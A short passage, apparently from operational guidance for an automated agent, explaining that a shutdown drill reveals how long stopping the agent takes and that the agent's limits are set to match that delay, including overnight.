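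The practice also shows how long it takes to stop the agent. If it takes 20 minutes, the agent's limits have to be low enough that the owner can accept 20 more minutes of bad orders. If the owner is asleep when the first warning arrives, stopping the agent may take eight hours.
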